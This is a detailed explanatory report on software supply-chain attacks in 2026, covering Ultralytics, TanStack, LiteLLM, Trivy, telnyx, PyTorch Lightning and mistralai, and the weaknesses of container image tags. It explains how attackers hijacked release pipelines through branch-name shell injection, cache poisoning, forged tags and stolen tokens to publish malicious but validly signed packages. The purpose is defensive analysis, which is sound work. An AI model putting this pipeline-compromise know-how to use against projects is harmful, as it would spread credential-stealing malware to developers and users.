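A researcher can type the right name, install from the right index and still receive malicious code, because an intruder may have published a new version of the genuine package. The attackers who altered LiteLLM in March 2026 did this with a stolen publishing credential. Other intruders take over a project's release pipeline, so that the project's own systems produce the malicious version, often with a valid signature.

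### How an intruder gets into a release pipeline

Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub and run their pipelines on GitHub Actions, a service that starts a temporary machine for each job. A workflow file in the repository lists the events that start a job and the commands the job runs. A typical release job copies the code, installs build tools, restores files that earlier jobs saved in a cache, builds the package, logs in to PyPI and uploads the result.

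An intruder can exploit each of these steps. A change to the source code is fairly easy to spot because it appears in the project's history. Altering a build tool or a cached file leaves the source untouched, so someone reviewing the repository finds nothing wrong. An intruder who can edit the workflow can make the job build from a different repository. Malicious code running inside the job can also steal the job's login credential and upload packages itself.

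Only accounts with permission can edit a repository, but anybody can open a pull request, which proposes a change for the maintainers to accept or reject. Projects often run automatic jobs on new pull requests, for example to check the formatting. GitHub normally withholds the project's secrets from these jobs when the pull request comes from an outsider. However, a workflow triggered by `pull_request_target` runs with the project's own permissions, which is convenient for tasks such as labelling pull requests but safe only if the job never runs anything the outsider wrote.

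### Ultralytics, December 2024

Ultralytics publishes a Python package for the YOLO family of object-detection models. One of its workflows ran with the project's permissions whenever somebody opened a pull request, and it copied the name of the contributor's branch into a shell command. Contributors choose their own branch names, which can include characters that a shell treats as instructions. The attacker opened pull requests whose branch names contained commands, and the workflow ran those commands without a maintainer having to read or accept the pull requests.

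Security researcher Adnan Khan had reported the same type of flaw in Ultralytics' workflow code that August. The project fixed it, but a later change brought it back. A workflow avoids the flaw by passing the branch name to its script in a variable, which the shell treats as plain text.

The commands gave the attacker access to the cache that the release job used. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis*, the malicious code entered the package from this cache during the build, so the published files contained code that was not in the source repository. The first malicious version, 8.3.41, appeared on 4 December. Ultralytics released 8.3.42 the next day as a replacement, but it came from the same pipeline and was also malicious.

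The code downloaded XMRig, a program that mines the cryptocurrency Monero, and ran it on users' machines to earn money for the attacker. Mining keeps a processor busy, so users had much more reason to investigate than if the code had copied SSH keys and then stopped. Some users of Google Colab, a hosted notebook service, reported that Google had blocked them for abusive activity. Another user compared version 8.3.41 on PyPI with the source code on GitHub and reported the difference on the project's issue tracker.

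The next two versions, 8.3.43 and 8.3.44, were clean. On 7 December the attacker published 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, this time without using the pipeline. The release workflow still had access to an old PyPI token that nobody had revoked. PyPI thinks the token may have dated from before Ultralytics changed how it published.

### Trusted publishing and attestations

The older way to publish from a pipeline is to create a token on PyPI and store it among the pipeline's secrets. Such a token works from any computer until somebody revokes it. Ultralytics had moved to trusted publishing, in which the pipeline proves its identity each time and receives a temporary credential:

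1. A maintainer registers on PyPI the repository and the workflow that may publish the project.
2. When the release job runs, GitHub issues it an identity token, a signed statement that names the repository and workflow.
3. The job sends this statement to PyPI, which checks GitHub's signature and compares the names with the registered ones.
4. If they match, PyPI issues a credential that expires after 15 minutes, and the job uses it to upload the package.

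The job can also use the same identity token to create an attestation, a signed record of which repository and pipeline produced a file. It presents its identity to Sigstore, a public signing service, and receives a certificate that is valid for only a few minutes. It uses this certificate to sign the file's hash, and Sigstore enters the signature in a public log. Anyone can then check that the file on PyPI is the one the job signed. PyPI had begun accepting attestations only a few weeks before the Ultralytics attack.

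These records helped investigators separate the two halves of the attack. Versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 had attestations from Ultralytics' own workflow, so they had not been uploaded with a stolen token. The malicious code must have been in the repository or added during the build, and investigators traced it to the cache. Versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 had no attestations and matched no activity in the source repository, which pointed to a stolen token.

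PyPI predicted that attacks like the second one would become less effective once installers recorded where each package normally came from and could notice a missing attestation. That check would have flagged 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, but it would have accepted 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 because the registered workflow had published them.

The attack also revealed a weakness in how projects adopt trusted publishing. Setting it up does not revoke a project's old tokens, because some projects need both methods. PyPI noted that a token left unused while a project releases through trusted publishing is probably unnecessary and should be revoked. Investigators also noticed a second weakness, which had no effect on this attack. A project can run its release job in a GitHub environment, a named setting that can have its own approval rules. If the maintainer forgets to tell PyPI to require that environment, PyPI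 will accept uploads from jobs outside it, and at the time it gave no warning. PyPI opened tracking issues for both weaknesses.

PyPI recommended that maintainers avoid `pull_request_target` and shared caches in build and release jobs, and check workflows with a tool such as zizmor, which looks for insecure settings. It also recommended pinning build dependencies to exact versions with hashes, and replacing every long-lived secret after an attack. PyPI wrote that following a handful of such practices was enough to avoid becoming a target, but the next case suggests that was too optimistic.

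### TanStack's valid attestations

TanStack is a collection of JavaScript libraries for building web applications, published on npm, the main public index for JavaScript packages. In May 2026 it already had much of the recommended protection. According to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*, every maintainer logged in with a second factor, and the project used trusted publishing so that there would be no long-lived npm token to steal.

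On 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious package versions through TanStack's pipeline. Centraleyes' *The TanStack Breach and the Fragility of Trusted Code* reports that these were two versions of each of 42 packages, all published between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. The attack also affected OpenAI.

The blog Security Horror (2026) describes the last steps. The release workflow built with dependencies that the attackers had supplied, so their programs ran inside the job. These programs read the job's identity token from the machine's memory, which let the attackers publish to npm as TanStack. The credential's short lifetime did not prevent this, because the attackers used it immediately from inside the job.

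The attackers needed the identity token, which is a credential, so CybelAngel's statement that they "did not steal any credentials" is true only of passwords and stored tokens. Trusted publishing had removed the secret that could be stolen and used a month later, but any code running in the release job could still obtain a working credential.

The malicious versions carried valid provenance attestations, which record how and from what source a package was built. CybelAngel calls this the first documented case on npm. A very similar case occurred on PyPI 17 months earlier, when Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 carried genuine attestations from the project's workflow.

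As Security Horror explains, provenance records which workflow in which repository built a package, and for TanStack that record was accurate. Provenance does not show that the build's inputs were clean or that the code is harmless. A provenance check can therefore block a file uploaded from an attacker's laptop with a stolen token, but it will accept one that the attacker built inside the genuine pipeline.

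TanStack's postmortem, as quoted by the news site devtake, says that the project had no internal alerting and learned of the compromise from a third party. It also says that the attackers' code broke the project's tests, "which made the publish step skip". If so, the malicious programs must have used the identity token to upload the packages themselves, because 84 versions still appeared on npm. TanStack's learning of the attack from outside is hard to reconcile with devtake's conclusion that the failing tests made it noticeable enough to detect.

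Removal was also slow because npm's rules stopped TanStack from immediately withdrawing versions that other packages depended on. According to devtake, they stayed available for hours. PyPI can instead quarantine a suspicious release, which stops people from installing it while somebody investigates. It was building this feature at the time of the Ultralytics attack and used it on LiteLLM in October 2026.

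### LiteLLM 1.107.0

LiteLLM had strengthened its release process after the March attack. According to IT-Administrator, the main changes were that the company published from a private repository through trusted publishing, signed its container images, and allowed only one account, bound to a particular laptop in the office, to approve releases. On 21 October 2026, an attacker got version 1.107.0 through this process.

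LiteLLM's director of security and one of its engineers published the company's full account two days later. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a mistake on 27 May, when a configuration file in a public repository exposed the master key to a deployment of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system whose AI agents wrote code and opened pull requests. The team soon noticed, overwrote the change and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

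The platform needed a GitHub token to open pull requests. The token it held came from the command-line login of the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, though LiteLLM could have created a separate account for the platform with narrow permissions. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and took this token. GitHub asks owners to confirm their identity again before some sensitive actions on its website, but not anyone using such a token. The attacker now had full control of every LiteLLM repository.

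Over the following days, the attacker added workflows to branches of internal repositories. The workflows ran on LiteLLM's pipeline and sent out any secrets it could read, including the GitHub login tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. The attacker also got into several other internal systems, mainly looking for keys for buying model output from AI providers.

With three engineers' accounts, the attacker could propose a change under one name and approve it under another. The attacker tried to make the repository that controlled releases build from a different source, but its approval restrictions blocked the change. They then used the owner's token to switch the restrictions off and pushed the change directly. According to Help Net Security, build records show that the release came from a repository called `Berri-AI/litellm`, whereas the real one is `BerriAI/litellm`.

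One engineer's token started the release and another approved it. The attacker used a third account to delete the workflow's records, which left investigators with fewer logs. Wherever LiteLLM had a safeguard, the attacker either removed it or satisfied it:

| Safeguard | What happened on 21 October |
|---|---|
| Restricted approvals on the release repository | The owner's token switched them off |
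| Approval from an account bound to an office laptop | LiteLLM had relaxed the rule that week, and a stolen token gave the approval |
| Trusted publishing | The upload came from the genuine pipeline |
| Signing | The pipeline signed the malicious files itself |

The release reached PyPI at 11:39 UTC. LiteLLM found out shortly before 13:00, and the files were unavailable by 13:23. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) cites Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. As with the counterfeit DeepSeek packages, there were probably fewer victims than downloads.

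An attestation check could have caught this release only if it examined the source from which the workflow had built the package. PyPI's attestations identify the workflow that published a file, and here that was LiteLLM's real release workflow. Checking the build source would have turned up the false repository name, but the person or program doing it would have needed to notice one hyphen. Comparing the package with the public source would also have worked, as it did for Ultralytics, because the source that LiteLLM tagged as 1.107.0 on GitHub did not contain the malware.

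According to its incident reports, LiteLLM now signs each release with a temporary key instead of a stored one, starting with version 1.111.0-dev.3, announced on 15 November. This removes another secret that a thief could take, but an intruder who controls the pipeline could still use it to sign a malicious release.

### The earlier explanation about logs

On the day of the attack, LiteLLM gave a different explanation of how the attacker got the tokens. Help Net Security reported that the company had found an unexpected user account with a harmless-looking name on an internal LiteLLM deployment exposed to the internet. The company believed the attacker had entered through a recently patched vulnerability and copied the engineers' GitHub tokens from the deployment's logs.

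LiteLLM said the tokens could have reached the logs through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In some situations, it had seen Claude Code include the user's GitHub login token in the body of a response. A LiteLLM deployment that logs responses could therefore log the token too, and anyone who could read the logs could then act as that user on GitHub.

In Jensen and Wang's account, which replaced this one, the owner's token came from the Agent Platform and the other two came from secrets in the pipeline. LiteLLM left the first explanation online with a note that parts of it were inaccurate or incomplete, and named the later post as the definitive record. News stories written before 23 October still give the earlier version about logs.

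A laboratory that records its coding agents' traffic should still treat the records as secret, because they may contain tokens. In Jensen and Wang's account, LiteLLM made more ordinary mistakes. It failed to revoke a key that it knew had leaked, gave an experimental system an owner's login, and let its pipeline hold engineers' personal tokens.

It is unclear who carried out the attack. The consulting firm Ankura (2026) reported two days later that nobody had established a link between it and the March attack on LiteLLM.

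### What two-person approval can and cannot do

LiteLLM normally required an authorised engineer to start a release and the account on the office laptop to approve it. Earlier that week, the company had temporarily let any two engineers start and approve releases, because it was shipping fixes more often than usual. The rule still required two people, but GitHub could check only that the requests came from two accounts, and the attacker held tokens for both.

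Requiring two approvals is a strong safeguard when stealing one credential doesn't help a thief get the other. At LiteLLM, the owner's token gave access to the pipeline, whose secrets included both engineers' tokens. A project that wants two independent approvals therefore has to keep maintainers' personal tokens out of any system that a single maintainer can control.

The original rule was better because an attacker elsewhere would also have needed the office laptop. Relaxing it made the attack easier, though the attack might have succeeded without the change. Jensen and Wang point out that an attacker with an organisation owner's token could have weakened or removed the rule anyway. They think the attacker used separate engineers' tokens mainly to avoid conspicuous entries in the audit log.

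Their explanation suggests that approval rules are useful even when an owner can override them, because the override is conspicuous. The restrictions on the release repository blocked the attacker's quiet attempt, so the attacker used the owner's account to turn off protections and push a change that nobody had reviewed. An alert at that moment, sent to several people who could halt a release, might have stopped the attack before publication. Instead, LiteLLM learned of the malicious version more than an hour after it appeared.

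A rule that an owner's GitHub token cannot change would be stronger still. devtake reports that GitHub, which runs npm, has outlined staged publishing, in which a new version goes through a review period before release. If the reviewer must log in separately to the package index with a second factor, a thief who holds only GitHub tokens cannot give the final approval. The attackers of TanStack and LiteLLM could not have passed such a check with the credentials they are known to have used, unless the reviewer approved the malicious version by mistake.

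## How one stolen credential led to the next in 2026

The credential that let attackers publish malicious LiteLLM releases in March 2026 probably came from an attack on another project five days earlier. Security researchers attribute both attacks, and several later ones, to a group that calls itself TeamPCP. The malicious code collected credentials each time, and the attackers seem to have used some of them to get into other projects. Some victims have confirmed such a link, but the evidence for other links is circumstantial.

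### Trivy

Many projects automatically run Trivy, an open-source program that checks software for known vulnerabilities, in their pipelines. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, reports in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that attackers exploited a badly configured GitHub workflow in late February and stole a token with wide permissions. The workflow used the risky `pull_request_target` trigger, according to Akamai's *The Telnyx SDK on PyPI Compromise* (2026).

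Aqua Security disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but some of the old ones still worked. The company did not revoke them all at once, so the attackers could have used a working token to steal the replacements, according to *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised* (2026), an entry in OSV's public vulnerability database.

Other projects often run Trivy through trivy-action, a ready-made step for GitHub workflows. A workflow usually refers to the step by a tag, a label such as a version number that points to one state of the code. Anyone with enough control over the repository can move a tag. On 19 March, at about 17:43 UTC, the attackers moved 76 of trivy-action's 77 version tags to malicious code, along with all seven tags of setup-trivy, which installs the scanner. Pipelines that referred to those tags ran the malicious code even though their workflow files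 had not changed. The attackers also published a malicious version of Trivy itself, 0.69.4.

To make the altered tags look old, the attackers copied the author's name, dates and description from each original commit (a recorded change to the code). But the copies lacked the originals' GitHub signatures, and copies dated 2021 were recorded as following a commit from March 2026.

Aqua Security's technical description counts 75 forged tags, while its timeline and OSV count 76. The company gives two reasons why the tag for version 0.35.0 was not forged. GitHub's immutable releases feature protected it, and it already pointed to the latest code, which the attackers used as the base for their forgeries. The second reason is more convincing, because Aqua Security warns that immutable releases do not stop people from moving tags. It advises workflow owners to identify each step by its full commit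 hash, which nobody can redirect to different code.

The altered step stole credentials first and then ran the real scan, so users saw the output they expected. On GitHub's own machines, it searched the memory of the process that holds a job's secrets. On machines that organisations ran themselves, it looked in more than 50 places for SSH keys, cloud keys, database passwords and tokens for publishing packages. If it could not reach the attackers' server, it tried to upload the encrypted data to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account.

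Aqua Security says it contained the attack at 20:38 UTC, but it lists trivy-action as unsafe until 05:40 the next morning. On 22 March the attackers got back in, published two more malicious Trivy images and made some of the company's internal repositories public.

### LiteLLM's publishing token

LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy as a security check. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) lists three weaknesses that together could have exposed the pipeline's publishing credentials. The pipeline did not pin Trivy's version, so it could install a malicious release. All the steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets meant for other steps. The credentials for publishing to PyPI and two container registries were long-lived and stored in that environment.

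Somebody certainly uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI without using LiteLLM's pipeline. Good evidence suggests that the credential came from Trivy, but this is an inference. Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, called it their "present understanding" and had hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, to confirm the source.

Reports disagree about how the attackers stole the token. Snyk reports that a compromised GitHub step took it from a GitHub machine, but Dholakia and Jaff say that everything ran on CircleCI, a different pipeline service. Snyk also says that LiteLLM installed Trivy through a Linux package manager, which fits the malicious 0.69.4 program better than the altered GitHub step. That program was available for less than three and a half hours on 19 March. If it was the source, the attackers had the token for more than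 four days before they used it.

The attackers also controlled a maintainer's GitHub account, and Dholakia and Jaff did not explain how the attackers got it. When people began reporting the malware on GitHub, 73 accounts posted 88 junk comments in 102 seconds, and the attackers used the maintainer's account to close the discussion. According to Snyk, the comments came from real developers' accounts that had been compromised earlier.

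FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* argues that trusted publishing would have prevented the attack. Trusted publishing would have removed the stored PyPI token, but PyPI did not list CircleCI as a supported service, so LiteLLM would first have had to move its releases elsewhere. A malicious scanner that shared an environment with the release step might still have taken a working credential, as malicious code did at TanStack. LiteLLM has since separated its tests, security scans and publishing into different environments.

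### How long the LiteLLM releases were live

The two versions were uploaded on 24 March, the first at 10:39 UTC. Estimates of how long people could install them differ by more than two hours.

| Source | Time live | Quarantine (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | No time given |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 11:25 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | About 13:11, counting from 10:39 |
| Snyk | About 3 hours | About 13:38 |

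FutureSearch's own records contradict its figure. The log of McMahon's investigation in FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) shows that at 11:58, 33 minutes after the supposed quarantine, he downloaded 1.82.8 from PyPI into an isolated container to confirm that it was still there.

PyPI's account closely matches the log. It puts the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, at 11:58, when McMahon emailed PyPI's security team. PyPI also carried out the quarantine, so its figure of 2 hours and 32 minutes is the best one. Snyk's estimate is close to it.

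Despite its 40-minute estimate, LiteLLM warned that anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 might be affected, so the longer window is safer for people checking their own machines.

### What the download counts mean

FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads of the two malicious versions in PyPI's public download logs (14,532 of 1.82.7 and 32,464 of 1.82.8). It counted only the 46 minutes it thought the versions were live, so its figure is compatible with PyPI's count of more than 119,000 over the full period.

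The malicious versions averaged about 780 installs a minute, compared with LiteLLM's normal rate of roughly 1,700. From these rates, PyPI estimated that 40 to 50% of all LiteLLM installs fetched the newest version. The estimate is approximate because it assumes that people install LiteLLM at the same rate all week.

Either count could overstate or understate the number of victims. An automated job may download a package every time it runs, so one team can account for hundreds of downloads. Mirrors and security researchers download packages without running them, as McMahon did at 11:58. The malicious code in version 1.82.7 ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy. On the other hand, a company's cache may download a file once and pass it to many machines.

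FutureSearch overstated the evidence when it wrote that the malware ran in 23,142 environments, one for each pip download of 1.82.8. The startup hook ran only if a new Python process started after the install, and some downloads may never have led to an install. The number of environments also isn't the number of people affected, since automated jobs create and discard environments all day.

FutureSearch also found 2,337 packages on PyPI that list LiteLLM as a dependency and checked whether their version limits at the time allowed the malicious releases.

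| Version limit on LiteLLM | Packages | Allowed the malicious versions? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 283 | Yes |
| Minimum version only | 1,388 | Yes |
| Maximum version, set too high to exclude them | 383 | Yes |
| Maximum version low enough to exclude them | 74 | No |
| One exact, safe version | 209 | No |

The first three rows add up to 2,054 packages, or 88%. This does not mean that 88% of users were at risk, because the figure counts obscure and popular packages equally, and many users would already have had a suitable older version installed or a lock file that specified one. However, FutureSearch counted only direct dependencies, and a package that depends on one of the 2,054 could also have brought in the malware.

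Limiting versions in one project does not protect the other tools on the same machine. McMahon's own project had an old version of LiteLLM and a rule that excluded newer ones. But uvx, a command that runs a single tool in a separate environment, downloaded the infected version 1.82.8 for the Cursor plugin six minutes after the attackers published it. Reopening Cursor after the clean-up triggered the malicious package again.

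### telnyx

On 27 March, three days after the LiteLLM attack, an attacker published two malicious versions of telnyx, the Python package for a company that sells voice and messaging services. The first version was faulty, but the second, published 16 minutes later, worked.

Averlon's *GHSA-955r-262c-33jc* (2026), a copy of the package's security advisory, confirms that the attacker used compromised PyPI credentials and bypassed the project's release pipeline. The source of those credentials is less certain. PyPI attributes both the LiteLLM and telnyx releases to a token exposed through Trivy, while Akamai says only that the attackers "appear" to have reused stolen credentials. Telnyx (2026) described the attack as part of the same campaign but was still investigating how the attacker got in. The token could have come from a pipeline that ran Trivy or from a machine that installed LiteLLM.

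The malicious code downloaded its next stage, which was hidden in a sound file. On Linux it stole credentials, and on Windows it installed a program that let the attackers control the machine remotely.

The reported times differ here too. PyPI says the malicious versions were live for 3 hours and 42 minutes, whereas Telnyx says they were live from 03:51 to 10:13 UTC, which is 6 hours and 22 minutes. PyPI's figure is preferable because its own system automatically quarantined the package after reports from people it trusts. Neither organisation explains the difference, so anyone checking installation logs should cover the longer period. Telnyx has since adopted trusted publishing.

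### PyTorch Lightning

The PyTorch Lightning framework handles the repetitive parts of model training, so machines that use it often have access to cloud storage and graphics processors. On 30 April, an attacker published versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 thirteen minutes apart.

According to Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* (2026), importing the compromised package started a hidden background process. The process downloaded Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, if the machine did not already have it, and used it to run an 11-megabyte file of scrambled code. The code looked for GitHub tokens and the keys to Amazon, Microsoft and Google cloud accounts. It also targeted cloud services where companies keep their secrets, so it could steal secrets that were not stored on the machine.

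Sonatype says that the attacker had compromised the publisher's account. Lightning AI, the company behind the framework, has not confirmed this. Its advisory, reproduced in OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), was last updated on 12 May, when the root cause was still under investigation. Sonatype notes that the same publisher uploaded both versions, but that would also be true if someone had stolen a token from the release pipeline.

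Safety's *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* compared the malicious 2.6.3 with the clean 2.6.1 and found that most of the changes were legitimate. The attacker had started from three months of unreleased development work. This doesn't reveal how the attacker got in, because Lightning is open source and an outsider with a stolen token could have copied that code.

The Lightning attack may therefore not belong in the same chain. Neither Lightning AI nor Sonatype has traced it to a credential from Trivy, LiteLLM or telnyx. Anyone checking for the malicious versions should search for both `lightning` and `pytorch-lightning`, because the project uses both names and the published warnings use them inconsistently.

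### The mistralai package

The French AI company Mistral reported that a self-spreading program, or worm, published malicious versions of the company's packages after TanStack was compromised (Mistral, 2026). Mistral traced the attack to one developer's device and found no effect on its wider infrastructure. It closed the investigation on 14 May.

The attackers published the malicious TanStack versions shortly before 19:30 UTC on 11 May. Malicious Mistral packages for JavaScript appeared on npm between 22:00 and 23:00. Version 2.4.6 of `mistralai`, the Python package, appeared on PyPI between 00:00 and 01:00 on 12 May and stayed there for about three hours.

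Mistral did not say how the device became infected or which credentials the worm found on it. The simplest explanation is that the developer installed an infected TanStack package on a machine that held publishing tokens for both npm and PyPI, but this is an inference.

The nine malicious npm versions did not work because they referred to a missing file. The Python version worked, but only on Linux. When a program imported `mistralai`, the package downloaded a second program, `transformers.pyz`, and ran it in the background to collect credentials. Its name resembles that of Transformers, Hugging Face's popular model library, so a researcher might overlook it in a list of running programs.

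### How malware spreads through publishing rights

PyPI describes a cycle in which malware steals credentials from developers' machines and attackers use them to compromise more packages. People carried out the uploads in the early attacks of 2026, as far as anyone has shown. Self-spreading malware automates the same steps:

1. The code runs on the machine of somebody who publishes packages, or in a pipeline that publishes them.
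2. It searches for publishing tokens, or for a GitHub token that allows it to change a project's code.
3. It adds a copy of itself to the packages that those tokens control, gives them new version numbers and publishes them.
4. Users install the new versions. Some of those users publish packages themselves, and the code then runs on their machines.

The package index accepts each upload because the token is valid, and the new releases appear under names that people already trust.

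The malware's spread depends on how many new publishers each release reaches before the index removes it. Suppose an infected release runs on 1,000 machines, and one in 500 of them holds a usable token for one similarly popular package. Each infected package then leads to two more, so the number of new infections doubles every round. If the index removes each release after it has run on 500 machines, each package leads to only one more. If it removes them sooner, the outbreak shrinks.

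Automated attacks leave defenders little time to respond. The telnyx attack came nearly three days after the LiteLLM attack, but the worm reached Mistral's npm packages about three hours after TanStack's. Warning the owners of stolen credentials within three hours would be difficult even if somebody noticed the theft at once.

This type of attack had already reached npm in March. Aqua Security warned that attackers were using npm tokens stolen in the Trivy attack to spread malware there. Integrity360 (2026) dates the worm, CanisterWorm, to 20–23 March. It received instructions through the Internet Computer, a decentralised computing network. Snyk points out that domain registrars and hosting companies cannot shut down programs on that network, but one used by the Trivy malware was unavailable by the evening of 22 March because of a policy violation.

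Package maintainers can limit the damage by restricting each PyPI token to one project, since malware that steals a token for the whole account can infect every package the token's owner maintains. Trusted publishing leaves no PyPI token on the laptop to steal, so the malware would need something else, such as a GitHub login that can start a release.

### How strong the case against TeamPCP is

The evidence for a single attacker is strongest for Trivy and LiteLLM. The malware in both encrypted stolen data with the same public key. Wiz also found this key in the 23 March attack on KICS, a scanner made by Checkmarx. An imitator could have copied the key from the Trivy malware but would have had little reason to, because only the holder of the matching private key could read the stolen data.

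The other evidence is easier to fake. Aqua Security said the words "TeamPCP Cloud stealer" in the Trivy malware could be a deliberate false trail, but thought the attribution plausible because the methods matched the group's earlier work. BoostSecurity found similar taunts in the two attacks, including "teampcp owns BerriAI" in a repository description (BerriAI is LiteLLM's GitHub organisation). Security researcher Rami McCarthy found that 76% of the accounts that flooded the LiteLLM discussion had also joined a similar flood about Trivy.

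The telnyx malware put stolen data in an archive named `tpcp.tar.gz`, as the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks did. Safety warned that the use of the group's name in the Lightning attack might be opportunistic branding or a false flag.

LiteLLM attributed the malicious `mistralai` release to TeamPCP, but Mistral's advisory names only the worm. The servers used against telnyx and `mistralai` had network addresses that differed only in the last number. This suggests a connection, but unrelated customers of the same hosting company could also have such addresses.

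Someone other than the thief may use a stolen credential. Akamai reported that the ransomware group Vect had announced a partnership with TeamPCP. After the LiteLLM attack, Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's cyber division, told people to expect more break-ins and extortion attempts in the following weeks, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026).

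Corgea (2026) summarises an August analysis that used data from the March attacks to link the stolen credentials to more than 2,500 organisations. Corgea cautions that this figure measures exposure, since nobody has shown that attackers used every credential or that each organisation had installed LiteLLM.

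## Container images and other prebuilt environments

Researchers can skip most of an install by starting from an environment that somebody else has built. This is usually a container image, a file system with software already installed, which a program such as Docker uses to start isolated environments called containers. Many people use images to avoid the version conflicts that come with PyTorch and CUDA. They have to trust whoever built the image as well as whoever wrote the packages in it. In 2026, attackers who had hijacked Trivy and LiteLLM published malicious images under both projects' names.

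### Layers, tags and digests

A container image is a stack of layers, each an archive of the files that one build step added, changed or deleted. The build instructions, usually in a file called a Dockerfile, start by naming a base image, and later steps add layers on top. A lab's image might have Linux at the bottom, then CUDA, then PyTorch, then the lab's own code.

Registries are servers that store images. The two that matter most here are Docker Hub and GitHub's container registry. For each image, the registry keeps a manifest, a short document that lists the cryptographic hash of every layer. The image's digest is the hash of the manifest. Changing one byte in a layer changes that layer's hash, and therefore the manifest and the digest, so a digest always refers to the same content. Docker recalculates the hashes after a download and rejects anything that doesn't match.

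A tag is a label that the registry attaches to a digest, and anyone with permission to publish the image can usually move it to a different digest. Docker assumes the tag `latest` when the user doesn't give one, but that tag need not refer to the newest version. Tags that look like version numbers can also move, unless the registry forbids it. A user can give both a tag and a digest by writing `name:tag@sha256:` followed by the digest. Docker then uses the digest to choose the image, and the tag is only for human readers.

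Two machines with the same settings can run different software if they use a moving tag, because they may get new content at different times. `docker run` uses a copy already on the machine if there is one under that tag, whereas `docker pull` checks the registry. By default, Kubernetes checks the registry each time it starts a container whose image is tagged `latest` or has no tag.

### LiteLLM's images on 21 October 2026

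The hijacked pipeline that put LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI also built container images. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026), a summary on a Korean PyTorch forum, lists four tags that pointed to the malicious build: `v1.107.0`, `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable`. They pointed to it on Docker Hub from 11:46 to 14:20 UTC. On GitHub's registry, they pointed to malicious versions of three images (the standard one, one for use with a database and one that runs without administrator rights) until 13:51 UTC.

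This is what someone who downloaded the standard image from Docker Hub at noon would have received:

| What the user asked for | What arrived |
|---|---|
| `latest`, `main-latest` or `main-stable` | The malicious image |
| `v1.107.0` | The malicious image |
| `v1.106.2` | The clean image of that version |
| A digest recorded before the attack | The same clean image as before |
| The digest beginning `1bbcb1443bc9` | The malicious image |

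People who chose `main-stable` hoping for a well-tested version were no safer than those who chose `latest`. A digest protected only people who had recorded it while the image was clean. Anyone who copied the digest of `latest` into their settings at noon would have pinned the malicious image.

After the March attack, LiteLLM had made its Docker Hub tags unchangeable, as IT-Administrator also reports. This can stop an intruder from replacing the image behind an existing tag, but `v1.107.0` was a new tag that pointed to the malicious image from the start. The rule cannot have covered a tag like `latest`, which is only useful if it can be moved to newer images.

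LiteLLM had also started signing its images. In March, Dholakia and Jaff expected signatures to protect users even if somebody published with stolen PyPI or registry credentials, tampered with files in the registry or moved a tag after release. The October attacker instead used stolen GitHub tokens to publish through the genuine pipeline, so the malicious image carried a valid signature. LiteLLM replaced its signing key two days later, but people who check signatures need to stop trusting the old key, because the malicious image still passes verification against it.

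According to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026), several security companies spotted the attack within six minutes of publication. The LiteLLM team learned of it more than an hour later. The images stayed on Docker Hub 57 minutes longer than the files stayed on PyPI because, as Jensen and Wang explain, the team had to wake the people with access to the Docker registry.

### Finding out which image ran

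LiteLLM counted people as affected if they had run one of the four tags during those hours. That would miss a machine that downloaded `latest` at 14:00 and first ran it the next day, because `docker run` would have used the local copy of the malicious image. The count presumably also included people who ran `latest` at noon from an older local copy and were never exposed.

menow.fr's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 compromis* makes the related point that finding `latest` in a deployment file does not show which image actually started. It recommends comparing the launch history with the exact identifier of the image, and LiteLLM published the malicious digests for this purpose.

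Images built on top of LiteLLM's are harder to find. The sample Dockerfile in LiteLLM's *0 Critical/High Vulnerabilities* starts from `main-latest`. A lab that rebuilt such an image at noon on 21 October would have put the malicious layers underneath its own code, in an image with a new name and a new digest. A search for LiteLLM's published digest would miss this image, but the hashes of its lower layers would still match. An investigator can also copy the files out of the image and look for `cook.pth`, `cook.py` and `sitecustomize.py` without starting the container, since starting Python inside it would run the malware.

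The title of that LiteLLM page refers to a switch to a base image that reduced the number of known serious flaws to zero. That reduction is useful, but an image with no known vulnerabilities can still contain new malware. The new base image was identified by a moving tag, `latest-dev`.

In March, LiteLLM said its official Docker image was unaffected because it pinned its dependencies and did not use the malicious PyPI releases. People who built their own images with a plain `pip install litellm` while those releases were available did receive the malware, and it stayed in those images. Rebuilding may not remove it, because Docker reuses the layer from an earlier build if the instruction has not changed. Building without the cache avoids this.

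### The Trivy images

When attackers hijacked the Trivy scanner in March, the malicious version 0.69.4 went out on the 19th through Docker registries as well as GitHub, according to BoostSecurity. Teams that ran the scanner from its image were therefore exposed even if they never used the altered GitHub step. On 22 March, the attackers pushed images tagged 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 directly to Docker Hub. SOCRadar dates the removal of those tags to 01:40 the next morning. Anyone who knew that 0.69.4 was malicious could easily have mistaken 0.69.5 for the fixed version, as Ultralytics users could have with 8.3.42.

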